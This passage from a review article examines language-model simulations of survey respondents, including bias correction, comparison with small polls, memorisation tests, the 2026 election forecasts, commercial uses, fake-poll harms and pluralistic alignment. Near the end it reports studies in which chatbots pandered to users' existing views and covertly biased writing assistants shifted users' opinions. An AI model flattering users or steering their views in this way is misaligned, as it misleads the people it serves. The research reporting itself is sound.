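In the example, λ = 1 gives 54 percent again, while λ = 0.25 gives 51. Krsteski and colleagues applied both versions to the two Pew questions and to a survey of daily calorie intake, each with 100 human answers. Without correction, the average errors of four simulation methods ranged from 35 to 86 percent of the true value. With λ chosen to minimise uncertainty, the errors fell to between 3 and 5 percent, and the effective sample grew by up to 14 percent. With λ fixed at 1, the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 answers alone.

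The fall in error is less impressive than it looks, because the corrected estimates relied mostly on the 100 people's answers (the chosen λ averaged between 0.05 and 0.3). Those answers would have been right on average without any model.

This correction fixes the average but not the gap between groups or the spread of answers. If a model puts support at 90 percent in one group and 30 percent in another, subtracting 8 points from both leaves them 60 points apart. The correction can also make estimates less accurate for a group whose error differs from the overall error. When Krsteski and colleagues applied one correction to everyone in the calorie survey, the error for men fell from 13.9 to 8.7 percent, but the error for women rose from 4.6 to 7.3 percent. Correcting each group separately requires a human sample from each, and Wei and Zhu warn that very small samples make the correction unstable.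 The method also can't fix a survey that some kinds of people refuse to answer.

Researchers must use different people's answers for training and for correction, because a model looks more accurate than it is on answers it has learned from. With 1,000 human answers to divide, Krsteski and colleagues got the lowest error by using 200 to train the model and 800 to correct it.

### How many interviews a simulation saves

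*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* compares the accuracy of language models with that of small polls. It asked 16 models for percentages on 961 questions from seven survey programmes, and found them as accurate as polls of between 6 and 23 randomly chosen people. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a poll of 23 people is typically off by about 10 points.

A researcher can combine a model's estimate with real survey responses by counting a model worth 23 respondents as 23 extra people. With 100 real respondents, the model gets a weight of 23/123, and the combined estimate should be as accurate as a poll of 123. Weights estimated on six programmes and tested on the seventh gave results that closely matched this rule.

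Pooling helps a small survey more than the correction does, because pooling adds a fixed number of respondents, while the correction adds only a small percentage. But pooling also lets some of the model's bias into the estimate. This risk is greater for some questions than others, since the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error.

Asking more models helps little because they tend to make the same mistakes. All 16 together were about as informative as 25 respondents, barely more than the best model alone. When the best model missed by more than 5 points, the second best erred in the same direction 93 percent of the time, so agreement between models is poor evidence that they are right.

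Including real poll results in the prompt helped much more. On 246 questions from weekly American polls, Claude Fable 5.2's estimates were as accurate as a sample of 31 respondents without those results, and as accurate as a sample of about 50 when the prompt included the real results for half of the poll's other questions. Estimates for 20 subgroups, defined by traits such as age, race and party, improved the most.

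| Estimate for a subgroup | Worth in members of that subgroup |
|---|---|
| The poll's overall result, used for every subgroup | 15 |
| Claude's estimate without any real results | 27 |
| The overall result plus Claude's predicted difference | 116 |
| Claude's estimate when shown the overall result | 163 |

The method in the third row is simple arithmetic. Suppose Claude estimates support at 70 percent among young people and 60 percent among everyone, and a poll finds 52 percent among everyone. Adding Claude's 10-point difference to the poll result gives 62 percent for young people. Any error that is the same in both of Claude's estimates cancels out.

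This step leaves the predicted difference between the subgroup and the public unchanged, yet it made the estimates more than four times as valuable. Most of Claude's error on subgroups must therefore have been an error in the level of support that its estimates for the subgroup and the public shared, and its predicted group differences were fairly accurate. That is better than Ratto and Chen and colleagues found for other models and surveys. It does not hold for every model or group. Without real results, GPT-6 Luna was worth only 6 subgroup members, less than the overall result alone. For men and women, who differ little on most questions, the overall result alone was worth 179, compared with 34 for the best model without it.

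In the study, asking a few people every question worked better on a fixed budget than asking many people half the questions. Both designs averaged 50 interviews per question. Pooling Claude's estimates with 50 answers to every question was as accurate as surveying 81 people without Claude. Interviewing 100 people on half the questions and using Claude to estimate the rest was as accurate as surveying 72.

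### Prediction or memory

A common objection to favourable results is that the survey's findings may have been in the model's training data. There is some reason to suspect this for the General Social Survey, where Claude Fable 5.2 was as informative as 345 respondents, compared with only 13 to 79 on the other six survey programmes.

To test the objection, *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* used 250 questions from polls conducted between 1 October and 6 November 2026, after all 16 models had finished training. The models were worth 7 to 49 respondents. This is more than on the older surveys, but most of the new polls came from the United States and western Europe, where models do best, so comparing only American questions is fairer.

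| Model | General Social Survey | OpinionQA | New American polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 345 | 79 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 59 | 30 | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56 | 38 | 44 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 19 | 12 | 11 |

Memorization may have inflated Claude Fable 5.2's results, but the other models did about as well on the new polls as on OpinionQA. Showing models the overall result also continued to help. The researchers finalized their method before applying it once to two later polls, and found that showing the overall result made subgroup estimates from 11 models 3.7 to 9.8 times as valuable.

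New polls can repeat old questions, which makes them a weaker test of a model's predictions. In the weekly polls, the best model was as accurate as a sample of 75 respondents on questions that appeared more than once, but only 28 on the rest. Imam's test on surveys conducted after the underlying model's release has the same weakness, because 85 percent of its results came from repeated questions. The European model had an error of 0.0458 on this test, slightly lower than the statistical model's 0.0496. Taking the new national result and adding each group's last published difference from the national figure gave a lower error than either model, 0.0405.

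Memory of published results could help a model estimate what the public thinks, but it can't help the model identify which of Park and colleagues' participants disagreed with the majority, since their answers were new. It also doesn't easily explain the benefit of fine-tuning on SubPOP, because the models had been trained on the same web pages before fine-tuning.

Simulated results are harder to trust when the experiment is well known. Peng and colleagues tested whether digital twins, like people, tend to keep whichever option is already selected for them. The twins showed a strong effect in a well-known published version of the experiment and no effect in a new version.

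## Uses, harms and the dispute over what a model should reflect

Academic researchers usually check simulated opinions against a survey. Companies, campaigns and governments now use simulated opinions too, sometimes on questions that no survey has covered. In those cases, a distortion may go unnoticed until someone has acted on it.

### Who uses simulated opinion

The pharmacy company CVS Health has described its use of simulated customers in unusual detail. It works with Simile, a company co-founded by Joon Sung Park, who led the study that simulated 1,052 interviewed Americans. According to CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management*, the simulated customers draw on 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 people. Staff asked simulated patients which parts of their experience affect whether they keep taking their medication, and trust in the pharmacy ranked among the strongest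 influences. For a pet prescription service, staff tested six concepts in three days instead of the usual two to three months.

CVS reports that its simulations agreed with its own earlier findings up to 95 percent of the time. That figure is a best case, and CVS calibrates the simulated customers on earlier survey responses, which may already have contained much of the answer. An arm of CVS Health has invested in Simile, according to IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026).

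Polling companies are also moving toward simulated respondents. *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026) reports that YouGov bought Yabble, which sells synthetic responses, in 2024, and that Savanta now offers its clients virtual personas. In autumn 2025, Gallup began interviewing about 1,000 members of its panel to build simulated respondents with Simile. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter) promises that Gallup won't use the simulated respondents for its published population estimates or present them as human.

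In politics, the New York start-up Aaru advertises that its technology is "used to select candidates for office". Prime Radiant, a British research company, told Key that it was building a tool for a mayoral election that would suggest topics to canvassers street by street. The Spectator reported in 2025 that Morgan McSweeney, then chief of staff at Downing Street, was experimenting with synthetic voters. The magazine's Steerpike column reports that officials in several British departments signed up for software that imitates ministers, to try out proposals on the copy first. Most of these accounts come from sellers or from a single press report, and none shows that a simulation changed a policy.

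### Simulated voters in the 2026 elections

An election is a good test of simulated opinion because a model cannot have memorised the result in advance. Two research groups ran this test on the US midterms of November 2026, and their simulations erred in opposite directions.

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, simulated voters in the elections to the House of Representatives. They gave each persona a biography, memories of important events and, in some cases, news to read, then took it through the steps that survey researchers think people follow to reach an answer. The simulation put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, compared with 8.7 in the polling average. Personas with only demographic traits were less favourable to the Democrats, so the extra detail moved the estimate in the right direction but much too far. The 10-point error is measured against polls,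 not the election result. If the House polls underestimated the Democrats by 3.8 points, as Senate polls did on average, the error against the result would be about 6 points.

The Senate figures come from Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*, which tested 14 competitive races. Verasight drew 1,000 personas per state from a population model matched to the 2024 election result and current figures on party identification. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol gave the probability that each persona would vote for each party. Verasight fixed its forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day. The typical error in the table is the root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties. The last row is calculated from the first two.

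| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |
| Typical error without the average lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |

About two thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the shared lean towards Republicans, which may partly reflect the use of the 2024 result as a starting point. With that lean removed, the simulation distinguished between states nearly as well as the polls did. With 14 races, a difference of this size is also weak evidence that polls would be more accurate next time.

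Verasight sells access to a panel of human respondents, so it has a commercial interest in the result. But the forecasts preceded the vote, and anyone can compare them with the returns. In a familiar distortion, the simulated voters mostly got the direction of differences between demographic groups right but made the differences too small. The errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose behavior is hardest to predict from their party.

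Verasight's earlier work suggests that elections are an easy case. In the last of the four studies in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) tried to build the best simulation they could. They took 1,000 people from census records, used about 15,000 interviews to predict each one's party, ideology and past vote, and had GPT-5.4 give probabilities for 16 questions. The average error was 2.1 points on approval of Donald Trump and 1.8 on which party people would vote for, but 12.8 on whether people had heard about recent events in Venezuela and 11.0 on the federal budget. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the overall error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

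The average error was 13.8 points among Democrats and 11.7 among Republicans, because the simulation pulled both parties towards an even split. The language model may not be the only cause. Morris and colleagues predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate formulas, each based on demographic and geographic traits. This could produce many unlikely people, such as Republicans who voted for Kamala Harris, and a model would reasonably give them middling opinions.

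In a British test, the predicted election result depended heavily on the choice of model. On the day of a parliamentary by-election in Makerfield in June 2026, researchers gave six models the same briefing and simulated voters from an electorate of 42,265 built from census data. University of Salford's *Most AI models predicted a Reform win in Makerfield* (2026) reports that all six overestimated the vote for the right-wing party Reform UK, with predictions ranging from 38.5 to 80.5 percent. Reform received 34.5 percent and Labour won with 54.8, so four of the six models named the wrong winner. Every model made older voters and men more likely to support Reform, but most missed the Labour candidate's personal appeal and the tactical voting against Reform. GPT-5.4-mini came close to the result, but nobody could have known beforehand which model would be accurate.

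### Harms that have happened and harms people fear

The best-documented harm is that readers have mistaken simulated opinion for real opinion. In March 2026, Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, but did not at first disclose that the finding came from a simulation by Aaru. 50+1 (2026), a site that collects polls, found another case the same week. According to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*, the Public Sentiment Institute had added 114 AI agents to a sample of 373 people.

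Agents then made up almost a quarter of that sample. If their answers were off by 20 points, the published figure would be off by nearly 5. Counting them as people would also cut the margin of error from about 5.1 points to 4.4, even though extra agents add little new information, as the test with 5,000 simulated people showed.

Fabricated polls can do similar damage without any simulation. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that the company Median Strategies admitted in August 2026 to faking survey results in two prominent races, and called the exercise a social experiment. Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, had cited one of the polls as evidence of her campaign's momentum, according to *What to know about the fake election poll numbers shared and retracted* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026). Simulated respondents make such numbers cheaper to produce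 and give them a method that looks respectable.

Simulations that exaggerate the differences between parties could make people think the public is more hostile than it is. In Bisbee and colleagues' study, the partisans ChatGPT 3.5 simulated were more hostile than real ones, and in Levendusky and Malhotra's experiment, people who read about a polarised electorate placed the parties further apart. But nobody has yet traced a change in public attitudes to a published simulation. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns, fears a loop in which politicians take their idea of the public from AI and repeat it to the public. She told Karpas (2026), in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, that this would create a reality with "artificiality" at its core.

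Another feared harm is that governments will design policies for caricatures of the public. A minister who tested a climate policy on simulated rural voters might drop it because the model gave nearly all of them the most common rural view, even though a large minority of real rural voters would have supported it. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) warns of such uses but names no agency that has decided anything this way. It also argues that public consultation lets the people affected object, bring up things officials had not considered and hold officials to account. A simulation would not let them do this even if it predicted every answer correctly.

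Minorities face a particular risk because models tend to be less accurate for disadvantaged groups and there are fewer real answers to check them against. In Verasight's first study, GPT-4o-mini was off by about 15 points on average for Black and Hispanic respondents, and by as much as 30 for small subgroups. Morris and colleagues could detect these errors because they had interviewed the same kinds of people, but a company that simulates a group because it cannot reach its members has no interviews to compare.

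### The case for using it anyway

Defenders of simulation mostly propose it for decisions that would otherwise rest on guesswork. Gligorić, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, puts the cost of a four-week survey at $20,000 and suggests testing new questions on simulated respondents before paying for one, when a confusing question costs little to fix. The human survey that follows limits the damage if the simulation was wrong. The simulation must still be somewhat realistic, because simulated respondents who always have an opinion will not reveal that real people do not understand a question.

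Hard-to-reach groups are a more difficult case. CVS Health argues that asking patients about shame, fear or bad experiences with a medicine can be unethical or impractical, and that a simulation can combine what earlier patients have already said. Such a simulation is a reasonable way to choose what to study next, but its description of those patients can be no more accurate than the earlier studies, and it cannot include people who never took part in one.

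Polls also have serious flaws. Only about 0.5 to 2 percent of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts, according to Morris and colleagues, and the Senate polling averages were off by 6.4 points. CMOtech UK describes a study that found that where human respondents were recruited could by itself change a survey's conclusions. In the same study, simulated respondents from the company Electric Twin mostly gave answers within the range of the human samples. Simulated answers within the range of several flawed panels may share the panels' flaws, but a new survey of people would share them too.

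Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, replies that prediction and measurement are different tasks. Forecasters can predict an election from economic growth and the president's popularity without talking to a voter, and Recht accepts that language models predict some things very well. But a poll is supposed to measure what people think now, and predicting its result does not measure that. Pollsters blur the distinction in practice by using models to correct for people who do not respond. The distinction matters most when opinion changes for a reason that could not be in the training data, because the simulated respondents will not change their minds as some real people do.

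One proposal is to match the method to the risk. Claudio Novelli, a researcher at Yale, told Karpas that parties should not use simulated focus groups to learn how voters make sense of politics. Parties might use them to test a message in an internal meeting, where a mistake is easy to reverse, but not to decide whether to join an alliance. Combining simulated answers with a human sample is safer, but it gives up much of the saving.

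### What default opinions do to users

A model's default opinions may affect people who never see a simulated poll. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) describes an early experiment on this, in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The assistant was GPT-3, with a hidden instruction to argue for one side.

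People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the others to argue its side in a given sentence, even though they wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves. In a survey afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The effect on opinion was small by the usual standards, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

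Two experiments published in 2026 tested biased AI writing suggestions on subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that people who saw the suggestions, including those who accepted none of them, ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three quarters of those with an assistant considered its suggestions reasonable and balanced. According to the abstract reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, the experiments had 2,582 participants in total, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

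These experiments show that an opinionated assistant can change what people say they think, at least for a few minutes. They do not show how much a commercial chatbot does so, because the researchers made their assistants argue one side throughout. The number of people who get political advice from chatbots may also be small. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of US adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that 13 percent of eligible voters in Britain used one for political information in the week before the 2024 election. Neither figure includes people who only write with an AI's help.

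In 2026, John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argued that chatbots draw people away from extremes and towards moderate views that experts share. According to a critique in UnHerd, he made simulated users discuss politics with popular chatbots and assigned half of them beliefs based on survey data. He calculated each user's final opinion as a weighted average, with 80 percent for the initial opinion and 20 percent for the chatbot's reply.

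The direction of the result therefore depended on what the chatbots wrote, and its size on the chosen weights. Suppose two users hold positions of 8 and −8, where 0 is the centre, and a chatbot replies to both at 1. The formula moves them to 6.6 and −6.2, which shrinks the distance between them by a fifth. If the chatbot instead told each user what they wanted to hear, with replies at 9 and −9, the same formula would move them slightly apart. UnHerd objects that the study cited for the 20 percent used chatbots instructed to persuade, which is a different situation. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views new study finds* reports that training a chatbot specifically for persuasion made it up to 51 percent more convincing. The simulated users may also have started with more extreme positions than real people hold, which would make any chatbot look moderate.

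An experiment with real people found no such moderation. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six chatbots, most about a policy topic and the rest about travel. Of those who discussed policy, 44 percent said the conversation had changed their views. The average distance between Democrats and Republicans did not shrink, and individual opinions spread out slightly, though not clearly more than among people who discussed travel. The six chatbots, which included Grok and Claude, had much the same effect on opinions.

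Chatbots may fail to moderate people's views because they agree with users too readily. *AI Pandering* reports that ChatGPT and Grok moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations about immigration, elections and vaccines, and recommended different news sources to users with different politics. These users were also simulated, so the percentages may not hold for real users. Overall, there is good evidence that chatbots influence opinion but only weak evidence that they make it more moderate.

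### What a model should reflect

If chatbots influence people, it matters which opinions they express, and governments have begun to take an interest. Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2025 US executive order on preventing "woke AI" and European rules against harmful manipulation by AI.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model could accommodate disagreement. An Overton pluralistic model sets out the range of reasonable answers in one reply. A steerably pluralistic model takes a particular perspective when asked to. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. On contested questions, developers usually aim for a fourth option, in which the model takes no side.

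A model could reflect the public's distribution of opinion. This is the obvious standard for a silicon sample, which exists to stand in for a population, but it suits a chatbot badly. On Pew's question about guns, a chatbot that matched the American public would tell six users in ten, chosen at random, that easy legal access contributes to gun violence and tell the other four that it does not. It would also repeat the public's prejudices and factual mistakes. Santurkar and colleagues warned for such reasons against blindly optimising the alignment score they had invented. Supporters can reply that the developer's own preferences have no better claim to be the default, and that a chatbot could report how opinion divides instead of giving one answer at random. That reply works for questions of value but not for questions of fact, such as whether vaccines are safe, which a poll cannot settle.

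A model can present a balanced range of views and let users choose among them. In Stray and colleagues' study, giving each side a paragraph made liberals and conservatives approve of GPT 5.4's replies almost equally. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and two paragraphs suggest two equal cases even where the evidence favours one. Hewitt and colleagues offer a way to judge the result without agreeing on the right answer, which is to compare how chatbots and deliberative polls change people's opinions. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it and questions experts, and researchers record how opinions change. Across 65 proposals, the chatbots tended to move people in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. Experts still choose the reading material, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge, and two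 processes can change opinions in the same direction for different reasons. But citizens can inspect and dispute a published procedure more easily than a developer's private judgement.

**The user's own group.** Some users would be better served by a chatbot that reflects their own group's views. One that reflects only educated liberals serves many people poorly, and a religious user may reasonably want advice that starts from their faith. But the chatbot may guess the user's group from a few clues and respond with a stereotype of it. A Republican who wants a tax policy explained could get the views of an imaginary, more extreme Republican, and would have no easy way to notice. The best way to avoid this is to let users choose the perspective and to keep it out of factual answers. People could still choose to hear only their own side, as they already can with newspapers.

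**No view.** Having a model express no political view is close to OpenAI's goal of no political bias and to the even-handedness that Anthropic tests for. Most users would lose little if a chatbot gave no opinions, since Bode and Groome report that people ask chatbots for political facts much more often than for judgements. But a model can still favour a side through the facts it includes, their order or the words it uses for a disputed policy, and refusing to answer can mislead when one side's claim is false. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) propose approximating neutrality instead in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible- But Here Is How to Approximate It*. A developer who cannot fully remove a model's political lean can still measure and reduce it, provided that the people who judge the replies come from more than one side.
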